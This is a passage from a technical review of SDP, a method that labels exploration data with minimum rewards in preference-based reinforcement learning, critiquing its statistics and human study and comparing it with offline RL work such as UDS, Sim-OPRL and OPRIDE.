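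SDP learns much more from ratings than from comparisons. With 100 judgements in Walker-walk, it reaches 931 from ratings and 490 from comparisons. This is unsurprising, because each rating gives the exact total reward over 50 steps, while a comparison only identifies the better segment. Ratings also use the same scale as the minimum-reward label. If the reward model has learned that random behaviour earns zero per step, a rating of 30 shows how much better another segment is. Comparisons do not determine the overall level of the reward. A person could not judge the exact reward of a walking robot from a two-second clip, so the rating results are closer to an upper bound than to a forecast for human raters.

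The third method in these experiments, Deep TAMER, picks actions according to the teacher's ratings of single steps. It scored between 31 and 74, even though it received 50 times as many ratings, taken from the value estimates of a fully trained SAC agent. Muslimani and Taylor had to adapt it substantially because the original had no separate actor network and used only the ratings −1, 0 and 1, so its low scores add little to the case for SDP.

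### How firm the count of 23 is

The authors used Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming that both groups of runs vary equally. For five runs per group, the test statistic is

$$t=\frac{\bar x_{\text{SDP}}-\bar x_{\text{base}}}{\sqrt{s_{\text{SDP}}^2/5+s_{\text{base}}^2/5}}$$

where $\bar x$ is a group's average and $s$ its standard deviation. For PEBBLE in Walker-walk, the difference is 316 and the denominator is about 64, so $t$ is about 4.9. If SDP made no difference, a gain that large would occur about once in a thousand experiments. The size of the gain is much less certain than its direction. A 95% interval calculated from the same figures runs from about 160 to 470 points, and for PEBBLE in Hammer it runs from 22 to 90 percentage points.

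The paper's error bars overstate the precision of its results. SURF's success rate in Drawer-open is 20% ± 35, which fits one run that always succeeded and four that never did. The usual 95% interval for five such runs would be ±56. The published intervals are a little over a third too narrow because they use a multiplier meant for large samples and a slightly low estimate of the standard deviation, but the p-values are unaffected.

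The tests do appear to be one-sided, however, meaning that they could detect only improvements. Muslimani and Taylor don't mention this, but where SDP lowers the average, the printed p-value is above 0.5. The demographic tables of their user study give clearer evidence. One pair of averages appears twice, in opposite order, with p-values of 0.258 and 0.742. These add up to 1, as the p-values of one-sided tests in opposite directions should.

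With two-sided tests, which count differences in either direction, the number of significant results falls from 23 to 20. The gains for SURF in Cartpole-swingup and for PEBBLE in Door-unlock and Drawer-open are no longer significant. Each comparison also has two chances to succeed, one on final performance and one on AUC, which makes false positives more likely. Requiring a two-sided p-value below 0.025 on at least one of these measures leaves 16 significant results out of 36. If SDP had no effect, the original rule would produce about two to four successes by chance, so 16 under the stricter rule is strong evidence of a real effect. Average final performance also rises in 33 of the 36 comparisons.

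Performance falls in the other three cases. In Door-lock, RUNE's success rate drops from 62% to 40% and SURF's from 70% to 60%. In Cheetah-run, RUNE's return drops from 682 to 617. None of these drops is close to significant, so the paper's claim that SDP never statistically hurt performance is correct for these tasks. But five runs can detect only very large losses. The 95% interval for RUNE in Door-lock ranges from a loss of 81 percentage points to a gain of 37, so the experiment can't rule out serious harm.

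On Cheetah-run, one of the five SDP + RUNE runs may have learned nothing. The final return has an interval of ±279, against ±68 for RUNE alone. Four runs near 770 and one near zero would give almost exactly the reported average and spread, and the AUC figures fit the same explanation. If so, SDP did not slow RUNE down in general, and the risk of a failed run would matter more than the average to an engineer who can train only once.

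The choice of function applied to the reward model's output may also have favoured SDP, since it could strongly affect learning. Each method used either tanh, which keeps predictions between −1 and 1, or leaky ReLU, which has no upper limit, depending on which gave better final performance. PEBBLE, RUNE and SURF used leaky ReLU on every task, while SDP used tanh on Walker-walk, Hammer and Drawer-open and leaky ReLU on the other six. SDP produced significant gains in 11 of the 12 comparisons on the three tanh tasks, but in only 12 of the 24 on the others.

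The baselines had the same two options, so this doesn't prove that the choice caused the gains. But choosing a setting by final performance and then testing final performance tends to overstate a method's performance, unless the final test uses fresh runs. SDP seems to have made the choice separately for each task, and its treatment of the entropy-exploration steps also varied by task.

### What changed between the two versions

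The 2024 version reported significant improvements in 15 of 27 comparisons (56%), compared with 64% in the version Muslimani and Taylor presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in April 2025. The earlier version did not include MRN or Cartpole-swingup, but it included the Meta-World task Door-open.

Most of the rise comes from these changes. On the eight tasks and three algorithms that both versions cover, the number of gains barely changed, from 15 of 24 in 2024 to 16 of 24 in 2025. The 2025 version added Cartpole-swingup, with gains in all four results, and MRN, with gains in three of eight results on the remaining tasks. It dropped Door-open, which had no gains in three results, from its main comparison. Adding those three results back would make the 2025 count 23 of 39, or 59%.

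Door-open also has the clearest sign of harm in either version. With 2,000 comparisons, adding SDP raised PEBBLE's success rate from 80% to 98% but lowered RUNE's from 80% to 56% and SURF's from 100% to 86%. SURF's AUC fell from 7,282 to 6,366, with a p-value of about 0.04 in a one-sided test for a loss and about 0.08 in a two-sided test. That loss is significant by the standard the paper seems to have applied to gains, and it is about as strong statistically as PEBBLE's AUC gain in Door-unlock, which the paper counts among its 15 successes.

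The 2024 version's claim that SDP "*never* hurt performance" is too strong. The 2025 version more carefully says "never statistically hurt", but its main results no longer include Door-open, the task that most challenges that claim. The task may have been dropped for an unrelated reason. Door-open was easy for the baselines, though, with success rates of 80% to 100%, and an algorithm that already works that well has little to gain from SDP.

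### Results with human teachers

Simulated teachers don't get tired or misread clips, so Muslimani and Taylor also recruited 16 people. Twelve had a background in AI or machine learning, one in another area of computer science, and three in other fields. Fewer than half of the 45 preference-learning papers they surveyed from 2012 to 2024 had tested a method on anyone other than the papers' own authors.

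The study compared SDP with PEBBLE on two tasks. In Pendulum-swingup, the agent has to swing a pole upright and balance it by twisting it. In Cartpole-swingup, it does so by moving a cart to which the pole is attached. Seven people took part in the first task and 12 in the second, with three doing both. A session went as follows:

1. The participant read the objective and some advice on judging behaviour, for example that a clip in which the pole swings higher is better.
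2. After watching examples of success and failure, the participant practised with the interface.
3. The participant watched pairs of two-second clips, with as many replays as they liked, and chose the better one or declared them equal.
4. The answers trained one run of SDP and one of PEBBLE, each with 40 comparisons in Pendulum-swingup or 48 in Cartpole-swingup.

SDP did significantly better than PEBBLE on both tasks, in either final performance or AUC. In Cartpole-swingup, SDP's average final return was 614 with teachers who had a computer science background and 649 with those who didn't. With the simulated teacher and the same 48 comparisons, SDP + PEBBLE reached 534, despite training for 500,000 steps instead of 300,000. On this task, people therefore seem able to teach SDP at least as well as the simulated teacher does.

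Each participant in Muslimani and Taylor's study judged both algorithms, so the design is within-subjects, although they call it between-subjects, a term for studies in which each person experiences only one of the conditions. Comparing SDP and PEBBLE within each person would remove the differences between careful and careless judges, but the Welch test they describe treats the two groups as unrelated and doesn't use that information. The order of the algorithms can also affect the results. A participant may judge the second algorithm's clips more accurately after practice, or less accurately after an hour of watching a pole, and they don't report which algorithm came first or whether the order varied.

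SDP's results also did not differ significantly by gender, age, education or computer science background, which the paper takes as a sign that it works for a wide range of users. The groups are too small to support that. In Pendulum-swingup, the average final return was 642 for people with a computer science background and 328 for the rest, with an interval of ±408 around the second figure, so a real gap of several hundred points could easily go undetected.

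The tasks given to human teachers, Pendulum-swingup and Cartpole-swingup, are among the easiest in the paper and were chosen because they need few comparisons. Each session covered 80 to 96 comparisons and took 60 to 90 minutes. At 96 comparisons an hour, a person would need about five hours for the 500 comparisons of Quadruped-walk and nearly 80 hours for the 7,500 of Hammer. The largest gains on robot-arm tasks were therefore measured only with simulated teachers. Participants also received quite specific advice about what counts as good behaviour, which probably brought their answers closer to the true reward than untrained judgement would have.

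As of October 2026, there is no known independent replication of these results, and no known later paper that uses SDP as a baseline. The code is public, so repeating the simulated experiments should be fairly easy. The most useful addition would be a PEBBLE baseline that never receives the random-policy data, with the same number of comparisons and more than five runs per task.

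## Why a false low reward can help, and labels that depend on uncertainty

Minimum-reward labels are older than SDP. The theory behind them comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot act during training. *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) studies datasets in which a few transitions have true rewards and most have none. Its method, unlabeled data sharing (UDS), shifts the reward scale so that the task's lowest reward is zero, and gives every unlabelled transition that reward. It then trains an ordinary offline algorithm on all the data. The method often works even though many of those zeros are false.

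Keeping a transition with a false low reward can help because the critic still learns where the action leads. Suppose an unlabelled transition has a true reward of 0.5 and ends in a state worth 50. With $\gamma=0.99$, the correct target for the critic is $0.5+0.99\times 50=50$. A zero label lowers the target only to 49.5, so the critic still learns that the action has a high value. Without the transition, the critic would have to estimate that value from other data. The error is larger when many false zeros follow one another, because the individual errors add up.

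### What false zeros cost and what they buy

Yu and colleagues compare the learned policy $\pi$ with $\pi_\beta$, the average behaviour recorded in the combined dataset. With high probability, the expected return $J$ satisfies

$$J(\pi)\ \ge\ J(\pi_\beta)-\text{reward bias}-\text{sampling error}+\frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}D(\pi,\pi_\beta)$$

The last term is the improvement that the algorithm finds within the data. $D$ measures how far the policy departs from the recorded behaviour, and the algorithm applies a penalty of $\alpha D/(1-\gamma)$. Copying the data incurs no penalty, so the algorithm departs from it only if the apparent gain is at least as large as the penalty.

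The sampling error comes from having seen each state only a limited number of times. It is proportional to

$$\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb E\left[\sqrt{\frac{D(\pi,\pi_\beta)(s)}{|\mathcal D(s)|}}\right]$$

where $|\mathcal D(s)|$ is the number of recorded transitions from state $s$. With 100 times as many transitions from every state, this error falls to a tenth. Unlabelled data count in full here, since they show where actions lead just as well as labelled data do.

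The false labels enter through the reward bias:

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\big(d^{\pi_\beta}(s,a)-d^{\pi}(s,a)\big)\,\big(1-f(s,a)\big)\,r(s,a)$$

Here $d$ is how often a policy visits a state-action pair, and $f$ is the share of the pair's recorded copies that have a true label. If 20 of 100 copies have the true reward $r = 0.5$ and the rest are labelled zero, the average label is 0.1 and the shortfall $(1-f)r$ is 0.4. The bias does harm only when the recorded behaviour visits pairs with such shortfalls more often than the learned policy does, because the false zeros have then driven the policy away from rewards in the data.

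This explains when accepting more bias to reduce sampling error should help. If the unlabelled data have the same distribution as the labelled data, $f$ is the same everywhere, so the zeros multiply every reward by one constant and do not change the ranking of policies. If the unlabelled data are poor, $r$ is small and so is the shortfall. Long tasks also favour UDS, because the bias grows with $1/(1-\gamma)$ and the sampling error grows roughly with its square. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the factor in front of the bias by 10 and the factor in front of the sampling error by about 110. The proof assumes a finite set of states and actions that all appear in the data, so for robots it is only a guide.

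### Where zero labels worked

The most informative experiment uses Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with 10,000 labelled transitions and about a million unlabelled ones. Scores are averaged over ten runs and scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The "selected zeros" variant keeps only some of the unlabelled data.

| Labelled data | Unlabelled data | Labelled only | Zero labels | Selected zeros | True labels on all data |
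|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Random | 77.1 | 78.8 | 82.1 | 86.1 |
| Expert | Medium | 77.1 | 64.8 | 78.1 | 64.6 |
| Expert | Expert | 77.1 | 108.4 | 106.1 | 112.3 |
| Medium | Random | 28.7 | 9.9 | 33.2 | 38.9 |
| Medium | Expert | 28.7 | 106.7 | 108.9 | 107.5 |
| Random | Medium | 9.6 | 47.1 | 63.5 | 69.8 |
| Random | Expert | 9.6 | 95.9 | 101.2 | 102.8 |

Zero labels lower the score in two of the seven cases. With expert labelled data and medium unlabelled data, true labels score just as low (64.6), so the false labels don't explain the drop. Yu and colleagues say UDS helps in this case, but their scores show that it hurts. With medium labelled data and random unlabelled data, true labels raise the score from 28.7 to 38.9 and zeros cut it to 9.9, so the false labels cause the drop.

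That second failure matters most for preference-based learning, because an agent early in training also has a lot of random data and a little mediocre data. Yu and colleagues argue that the random data add neither good behaviour nor much useful coverage, which leaves only the bias. Hopper's reward function probably contributes too. It adds 1 to the reward for every step on which the robot has not fallen, so even random steps may have rewards well above the minimum.

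Giving unlabelled data zero reward helps most when those data are better than the labelled data, even though the zeros are then most wrong. A conservative algorithm stays close to the recorded behaviour, which helps if that behaviour is expert, whatever its labels, but not if it comes from exploration.

Zero labels also did well on tasks that give a reward only for success. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot has to reach a goal in a maze. Adding zero-labelled data to 10,000 expert transitions raised the score from 17.2 to 82.7 in a medium maze and from 0.7 to 33.1 in a large one. With true labels, the scores were 83.1 and 50.2. The average success rate rose from 33.4% to 56.4% on four door and drawer tasks from Meta-World, and it rose from 60.8% to 67.3% on ten tasks with camera images.

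Yu and colleagues found that about 60% of the unlabelled data succeeded at the task of interest. The zeros would have been correct if the data were all failures, so they conclude that more than half of the labels were wrong. If the 60% counts whole attempts, the share of wrong labels is smaller, because in these tasks the steps before success do earn zero.

### Selecting which zeros to keep

Selection reduces the bias while keeping some of the extra data. Considering the bias alone, Yu and colleagues derive the best mix of data as

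$$d(s,a)\ \propto\ \sqrt{d_{\mathrm L}(s,a)\,d^{\pi}(s,a)}$$

where $d_{\mathrm L}$ is the frequency of a state and action in the labelled data. A pair that never occurs there gets no weight, since all its labels would be false zeros. When the derivation includes sampling error as well, the best mix still puts weight where the learned policy goes.

These frequencies are hard to estimate, so Yu and colleagues use an existing filter called conservative data sharing. It keeps an unlabelled transition only if a conservative estimate of its long-term value exceeds a chosen percentile of the values in the labelled data. The filter can therefore keep a step labelled with zero reward if it leads towards a valuable state, and it tends to remove aimless steps. It raises the worst Hopper result from 9.9 to 33.2, average success on the Meta-World tasks from 56.4% to 71.2%, and average success on the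 image tasks from 67.3% to 75.0%. It slightly reduces performance when all the data are expert and there is nothing to filter out.

### Zeros against predicted rewards

Instead of using zeros, one can train a reward model on the labelled data and predict the missing rewards, as *Leveraging Unlabeled Data Sharing through Kernel Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) does. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, predicted rewards usually did worse than zeros. In a three-run comparison on Hopper with expert labelled data, prediction scored 67.6 with random unlabelled data and 51.7 with medium data, compared with 78.6 and 64.4 for zeros. In both single-goal mazes, prediction scored 0. The exceptions included closing a door, which succeeded 99.3% of the time with predicted rewards and 12.3% with zeros.

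Yu and colleagues explain the general pattern by the direction of the error. A predicted reward can be too high, which a zero label never is, and training moves the policy towards these overestimates because it favours high rewards. An offline agent never discovers these errors. The argument for zero labels is weaker when the agent keeps acting, as in PEBBLE, because it then usually has the chance to discover them.

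### Why pessimistic algorithms tolerate wrong rewards

Offline algorithms can sometimes learn good policies without correct rewards. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced every reward in a dataset with zero, a random number between 0 and 1, or the negative of the true reward. Episodes in the medium-quality Hopper data lasted 457 steps on average, out of a possible 1,000. The offline algorithm ATAC learned policies whose episodes lasted 808 steps when trained with the true rewards and at least 997 with each kind of wrong reward.

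The cause is pessimism. Offline algorithms assume the worst about actions that the data do not contain, so they behave as if they were solving a constrained problem:

$$\max_\pi V^{\pi}_{\tilde r}\quad\text{subject to}\quad V^{\pi}_{c}\le 0,\qquad c(s,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the data never contain }(s,a)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$V^\pi_{\tilde r}$ is the policy's return under the wrong reward, and $V^\pi_c$ counts its departures from the data. If $\tilde r$ is zero everywhere, every policy has the same return and only the constraint matters. In Hopper, recording stops when the robot falls, so a policy can remain among the recorded states for a long time only by staying upright. Li, Misra and colleagues call this tendency to stay within the data a survival instinct. It helps with the task only if staying among the recorded states also happens to accomplish it, a property of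 the data they call positive data bias.

Part of the effect comes from the data preparation. The wrong-reward runs used data without the transitions in which the robot falls. On random Hopper data, ATAC's episodes lasted 79 steps with true rewards and 714 with zero rewards, but deleting the falls while keeping the true rewards raised the length to 567. Each algorithm's degree of pessimism was also tuned using the true score, which someone without a reward function couldn't do.

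It is also unclear how much of UDS's success this explains. Yu and colleagues used CQL, an algorithm that lowers its value estimates for actions outside the data, and CQL did badly with wrong rewards. On medium data from Walker2d, a two-legged robot, its episodes shortened from 991 steps to 105 with zero rewards. But they also shortened to 130 with true rewards once the falls were removed, so the zero rewards may not be the cause.

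The negative results are more relevant to exploration data. In HalfCheetah, a running robot, every episode lasts 1,000 steps, so length does not indicate quality. Policies trained there on wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitating the data. Training on datasets that mix many behaviours also required good rewards, because a policy can stay close to such data in many ways, most of them useless. Li, Misra and colleagues conclude that diverse data can even hurt performance when rewards are poor.

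### What changes when the agent keeps collecting data

Preference-based agents like PEBBLE lack most of what makes zero labels safe offline. They use SAC, which adds a bonus for random actions and no penalty for leaving the data, so nothing creates a survival instinct. STAR's conservative critic restores some pessimism. The data have no helpful bias either, because entropy exploration spreads visits as widely as it can. Episode length also adds no such bias, since the DeepMind Control Suite's walking tasks run for a fixed number of steps, as HalfCheetah does.

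Offline, the labels also cannot change which data exist. An online agent avoids regions with low reward labels, so the labelled share $f$ stays low where the labels are most wrong. The extra data also compensates less for wrong labels online. Yu and colleagues found that UDS helps less when there is less unlabelled data, and PEBBLE's 10,000 exploration steps add little to the hundreds of thousands that the agent will collect anyway.

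UDS combines zero labels with true rewards on a known scale, but preference comparisons leave the overall level of the learned reward undetermined, so the meaning of a zero is ambiguous. A zero is far below all of the reward model's predictions if they lie between 2 and 3, but it is one of the best labels in the buffer if they lie between −1 and 0.2. SDP avoids much of this problem by training the reward model on the minimum-reward labels before feedback starts.

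### Lower bounds: subtracting the uncertainty

A constant label treats a transition that the reward model knows well exactly like one it has never seen. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-pessimistic Reinforcement Learning*, instead subtract a margin that depends on how uncertain the prediction is:

$$\tilde r(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)-\Delta(s,a)$$

They choose $\Delta$ so that, for each state and action, $\tilde r$ is at or below the true reward with probability at least $1-\alpha$. A standard one-sided confidence interval is enough. If single rewards vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, then 100 labelled copies give a 95% margin of about 0.08 and 4 copies give about 0.41. UDS is the extreme case because it uses the task's minimum reward as the label, which is always a valid lower bound but doesn't use anything the reward model has learned.

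Each bound only has to hold separately. With 1,000 pairs and $\alpha=0.05$, about 50 bounds could fail without breaking the assumption. Fully pessimistic methods need bounds on long-term values, which are harder to obtain because each round of estimates builds on the one before. Zhu and colleagues can avoid this difficulty because a large unlabelled dataset shows where actions lead, leaving the reward as the main unknown. They require the labelled data to cover what the optimal policy does, and the combined data to cover what any policy might do.

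Their motivating case is deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, where a device records neural signals every second but a score for slowness of movement arrives only every 120 seconds. They show the principle on a three-by-three grid where the agent must reach a corner within two steps. The 120 labelled transitions come from an optimal policy that acts at random some fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time, and the unlabelled ones come from random exploration. Over 20 repetitions, lower-bound labels clearly beat plain predictions when $\varepsilon$ was small. The advantage shrank as $\varepsilon$ grew and the labelled data covered more of the grid.

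That makes sense because $\Delta$ is similar everywhere when coverage is even, and subtracting nearly the same number from every label hardly changes which action looks best. For preference learning, this suggests that lower bounds matter most after the first feedback sessions, when the teacher has judged only a narrow part of the exploration data.

### Upper bounds: adding the uncertainty

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating Exploration with Unlabeled Prior Data*, make the opposite choice. Their agent starts with old transitions that have no rewards, acts in an environment that does return rewards, and labels the old data with

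$$\tilde r(s,a)=r_\theta(s,a)+\frac1L\big\lVert f_\phi(s,a)-\bar f(s,a)\big\rVert^2$$

The reward model $r_\theta$ trains on rewards the agent has actually received. The second term is random network distillation. A network $f_\phi$ learns to reproduce the $L$ outputs of a fixed random network $\bar f$ on each new transition, so its error is large for anything the agent has not yet experienced. The method, ExPLORe, repeats the following cycle:

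1. The agent takes a step and stores the transition with its true reward.
2. Both $r_\theta$ and $f_\phi$ train on the new experience.
3. The algorithm relabels the old data with the formula above.
4. The policy and critic train on old and new data together.

At first, states in the old data have high labels because the agent hasn't visited them, so it learns to go to them. Once it arrives, the error shrinks and the label moves towards the true reward. The agent then returns if the reward is good and tries other recorded states if it isn't. A bonus on old data can draw the agent much further than an ordinary novelty bonus, which applies only to states the agent has already reached and so keeps it near the edge of its own experience.

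Li, Zhang and colleagues tested ExPLORe on six AntMaze tasks, three tasks with a simulated hand and three robot-arm tasks with camera images. All of the tasks gave rewards only for success. They report that ExPLORe often learned as fast as the best earlier method that was given the true rewards of the old data. However, the old data contained purposeful behaviour, such as runs to other goals in the maze or demonstrations of sub-tasks. Data from a random policy would lead the agent to far fewer places worth visiting.

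### One pair of transitions under each label

In an invented example that uses the margins calculated above, one action has 100 labelled copies and a predicted reward of 0.60, and the other has 4 copies and a predicted reward of 0.50.

| Label | Well-covered action | Rarely tried action | Label favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant minimum | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| Plain prediction | 0.60 | 0.50 | Well-covered |
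| Lower bound | 0.52 | 0.09 | Well-covered |
| Upper bound | 0.68 | 0.91 | Rarely tried |

Optimistic labels risk little reward when the agent can test them online. Suppose the agent can repeat either action at every step, and the rare one truly earns either 0.2 or 0.8. An online agent with upper-bound labels tries it. If the rare action earns 0.2 and the agent takes 200 steps to find out, it earns about $200\times 0.4=80$ less in total than with the other action. If the rare action earns 0.8, the agent gains an extra 0.2 on every later step, or 80,000 over 400,000 steps.

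An offline agent that picks the rare action can't learn from the result. A real dataset contains thousands of rarely tried actions, and a policy trained on upper bounds chooses those with the most inflated labels, so its errors won't average out. A policy trained on lower bounds sometimes misses a good action, but it doesn't rely on rewards for which there is little evidence.

In preference-based learning, the environment returns no reward, so the agent can visit a region many times and learn nothing about its value until the teacher judges a segment from there. ExPLORe's novelty term would still shrink with every visit. A preference-based version would need a measure that shrinks with feedback, such as the disagreement between reward networks that RUNE uses for its exploration bonus.

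### Optimistic questions and pessimistic policies

If only the teacher can reduce the uncertainty, the agent should be optimistic mainly when choosing questions. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) bases its algorithm, Sim-OPRL, on this principle. The agent has a fixed dataset without rewards and cannot act, but it can ask a teacher to compare behaviour.

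Sim-OPRL first trains several models of the environment on the data, and measures the uncertainty $u_T$ about where an action leads by how much they disagree. Several reward models, trained on the answers so far, give the uncertainty $u_R$ in the same way. For each reward model, the algorithm finds the policy that would be best if that model were right, with a penalty for entering poorly known parts of the environment. It runs these policies inside the learned environment and shows the teacher the two resulting trajectories whose ranking the reward models dispute most. When the questions are over, it trains the final policy on

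$$\tilde r=\hat r-\big(\lambda_T u_T+\lambda_R u_R\big)$$

where $\lambda_R$ and $\lambda_T$ set the strength of each penalty. Uncertainty about the reward therefore attracts questions during learning and repels the policy at the end.

The next table gives the number of comparisons, averaged over six runs, needed to get within 20 points of the best return on a 100-point scale. The alternative offline method, OPRL, picks recorded trajectories whose ranking the reward models disagree on. The online method, PbOP, can act in the real environment.

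| Task | OPRL, uncertainty sampling | Sim-OPRL | PbOP (online) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star MDP (a small test problem) | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Gridworld | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| Four-room maze | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| HalfCheetah, random data | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Simulated sepsis treatment | 642 | 225 | 75 |

HalfCheetah is the closest of these to an exploration phase, because its data come from a random policy. Sim-OPRL needs about 30% fewer comparisons there than OPRL, which can only ask about the random behaviour, even though no recorded trajectory shows competent running. This is consistent with Pace and colleagues' theory. Their error bound for questions about recorded data contains a factor that grows when those data cover the optimal policy poorly, and their bound for simulated trajectories has no such factor for the reward.

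Poor data still increase the number of comparisons needed, because they make the environment model less accurate. If errors in that model alone reduce return by $\epsilon_T$, limiting the total loss to $\epsilon$ takes a number of comparisons proportional to $1/(\epsilon-\epsilon_T)^2$. For a target loss of 20 points, a model whose errors reduce return by 15 points requires four times as many comparisons as one whose errors reduce it by 10. On the Star MDP, results got worse when Pace and colleagues removed the pessimism from the final policy or from the simulated trajectories.

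Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, keep the same division but ask only about recorded trajectories. OPRIDE trains several value functions, each on a different reward model, and picks the pair of trajectories that maximises

$$\Big|\big(V_i(\tau_1)-V_j(\tau_1)\big)-\big(V_i(\tau_2)-V_j(\tau_2)\big)\Big|$$

Suppose $V_1$ assigns two trajectories values of 10 and 4, and $V_2$ assigns them 5 and 8. The score is $|5-(-4)|=9$, and the teacher's answer will support one value function over the other. If $V_2$ had assigned 5 and −1, the two functions would differ by 5 on both trajectories, the score would be 0, and the answer would not help choose between them. The rule selects questions about differences that affect which behaviour is best, and skips those that only concern the reward in unimportant regions.

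After the last question, OPRIDE labels the whole dataset with the average of its reward models and subtracts nothing. To be pessimistic, it lowers the discount factor for the transitions in each batch whose value estimates vary most. With a reward of 0.5 and a next state worth 50, lowering $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.9 (illustrative values) reduces the critic's target from 50 to 45.5. Lowering $\gamma$ is pessimistic only when the next state's value is positive. If that value were −50, the same change would raise the target from −49 to −44.5. OPRIDE's formal setting has rewards between 0 and 1, but comparisons don't fix the level of a learned reward, so an engineer who borrows the method should check the sign of the value estimates.

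Yang, Hu and colleagues report strong results on Meta-World with as few as ten comparisons, far fewer than the hundreds or thousands in the SDP experiments. The results aren't directly comparable, because OPRIDE starts from a complete dataset instead of collecting its own. Sim-OPRL and OPRIDE give good evidence for choosing questions optimistically and acting pessimistically when the data are fixed. When an agent explores briefly, asks a few questions and then keeps adding to its replay buffer, pessimistic labels may also steer it away from the regions where its next question would be most useful.

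## When minimum-reward labels help and when they harm

In SDP, a minimum-reward label lasts for only part of training. The reward model first learns to predict the task's lowest reward, zero in the published experiments, for every exploration transition. Those transitions then go into the replay buffer with the same label. An agent update phase follows, in which the agent acts and trains for a while (20,000 steps in the control tasks) before the teacher's first query. Once feedback begins, the usual relabelling overwrites the zeros in the buffer. The harm from a false zero therefore depends on how far it is from the true reward and how long it lasts.

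### How far the true reward is from zero

Suppose a behaviour truly earns 0.02 per step, but all its steps are labelled zero. At $\gamma=0.99$, the critic undervalues it by $0.02/(1-0.99)=2$, which hardly matters when the maximum possible value is 100. If the behaviour instead earns 0.8 per step, the error is 80, and the critic gives a very good policy the same value as a useless one.

Giving minimum-reward labels to isolated good steps causes a much smaller value error than giving them to a good policy. If one step in 50 earns 0.8 and the others earn 0.02, the average reward is about 0.036 and the value error is about 3.6. These figures assume that the false labels stay in place, so they are upper limits for an algorithm that relabels.

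Muslimani and Taylor plotted the true rewards of random-policy transitions in three control tasks. In Cheetah-run, the highest reward was 0.007, so labelling these transitions zero would lower the value of even a behaviour made up entirely of the best random steps by only 0.7. The highest reward was 0.29 in Walker-walk and 0.9997 in Quadruped-walk, where it was almost the maximum for a single step. The 2024 version describes most of these rewards as close to zero, but for a few transitions in Quadruped-walk, a zero label is wrong by nearly the largest possible amount.

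SDP still improved three of the four algorithms on Quadruped-walk, which suggests it tolerates some badly wrong labels if they are scattered among mostly correct ones. On Cheetah-run, where the zero labels were almost exactly right, it improved only one. Accurate labels seem to protect against harm, but their accuracy doesn't predict how much SDP helps.

SDP's clearest failure, reported by Muslimani and Taylor, came when they gave it transitions from a fully trained policy in Cheetah-run and labelled them all zero. SAC's final return on this task is 794 over 1,000 steps, or about 0.79 per step. If their policy was about that good, the zero labels made the value of good running about 79 too low.

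Relabelling didn't rescue the agent, probably in part because SDP keeps the labelled data out of the query pool. The teacher never judges the expert's running, so the reward model can learn that running is good only after the agent has run on its own, and the false zeros give the agent no incentive to try. SAC also lacks the bias towards recorded behaviour that made zero-labelled expert data useful offline.

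Someone without a true reward function can still roughly check the data by watching 30 randomly chosen clips. If one clip in ten showed real progress on the task, the chance that none of the 30 would show it is about 4% ($0.9^{30}\approx 0.04$). At two seconds per clip, this takes a minute. This check would detect data from a competent policy, but not an occasional lucky step.

### What a single label can teach the reward model

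Every transition in SDP's pre-training set is labelled zero. A network can fit that set perfectly by predicting zero for everything, including good behaviour, so it's unclear whether pre-training teaches the network anything about which behaviour is bad.

In the first of two tests, Muslimani and Taylor skipped pre-training and set all the reward model's weights to zero, which also makes it predict zero everywhere. Performance in Walker-walk dropped a lot. This result is hard to interpret because networks that start with all weights at zero often train badly for other reasons.

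In the second, more informative test, they pre-trained the reward model on 50,000 made-up inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution. They left the rest of SDP unchanged, so the agent still received the real transitions. Final performance in Walker-walk was significantly worse than with real pre-training data, and they report the same pattern in Cheetah-run. So it matters which inputs the reward model learns to predict zero for.

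One plausible explanation is that an untrained network gives slightly different rewards to different states by chance. Training on real transitions flattens these differences in the states the agent visits early on, so they don't interfere with learning from the teacher's first answers. Made-up inputs rarely look like the joint angles and speeds of a walking robot, so training on them leaves many of the differences in place.

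The zero labels also do little if they are added only to the replay buffer. Muslimani and Taylor tested the offline method of Yu and colleagues in Walker-walk. They stored the zero-labelled transitions in the buffer, trained offline on them and then continued with PEBBLE. The final return was 104 ± 46, compared with 174 ± 100 for plain PEBBLE and 490 ± 50 for SDP + PEBBLE.

This result makes sense because PEBBLE relabels the buffer after the first feedback session, which removes zeros stored only there. If the reward model hasn't learned those zeros, its arbitrary predictions replace them. The offline training may also have left the agent with a poor starting policy, and this experiment can't separate the two explanations.

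In Walker-walk with ratings, pre-training the reward model and updating the agent worked better together than either phase did alone. Muslimani and Taylor saw similar results with comparisons in Cheetah-run and Door-open. The agent update phase changes the policy before the first query, so the teacher sees behaviour that differs from the data already labelled zero.

### Data from partly trained policies on related tasks

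An engineer may already have poor data from another task with the same robot. Muslimani and Taylor tested this case on three pairs of tasks. They collected 50,000 transitions from partly trained SAC policies, because a random policy does the same thing whatever the task, so its data would not have been a real test of transfer.

| Source of the data | Target task | Training steps of the source policy | Its score on the source task |
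|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-stand | Walker-walk | 5,000 | 194 |
| Quadruped-walk | Quadruped-run | 100,000 | 184 |
| Drawer-open | Door-open | 50,000 | 14% success |

They describe these scores as about 15% to 20% of what a fully trained policy achieves.

The 2024 version reports that SDP with this data outperformed PEBBLE in two of the three target tasks. The 2025 version calls the transfer successful in all three because SDP did about as well with related-task data as with target-task data. Both claims can be true because, in Door-open, even SDP with target-task data did not significantly beat PEBBLE, which already succeeded 80% of the time. However, similar averages over a handful of runs don't show that the two kinds of data are equally good.

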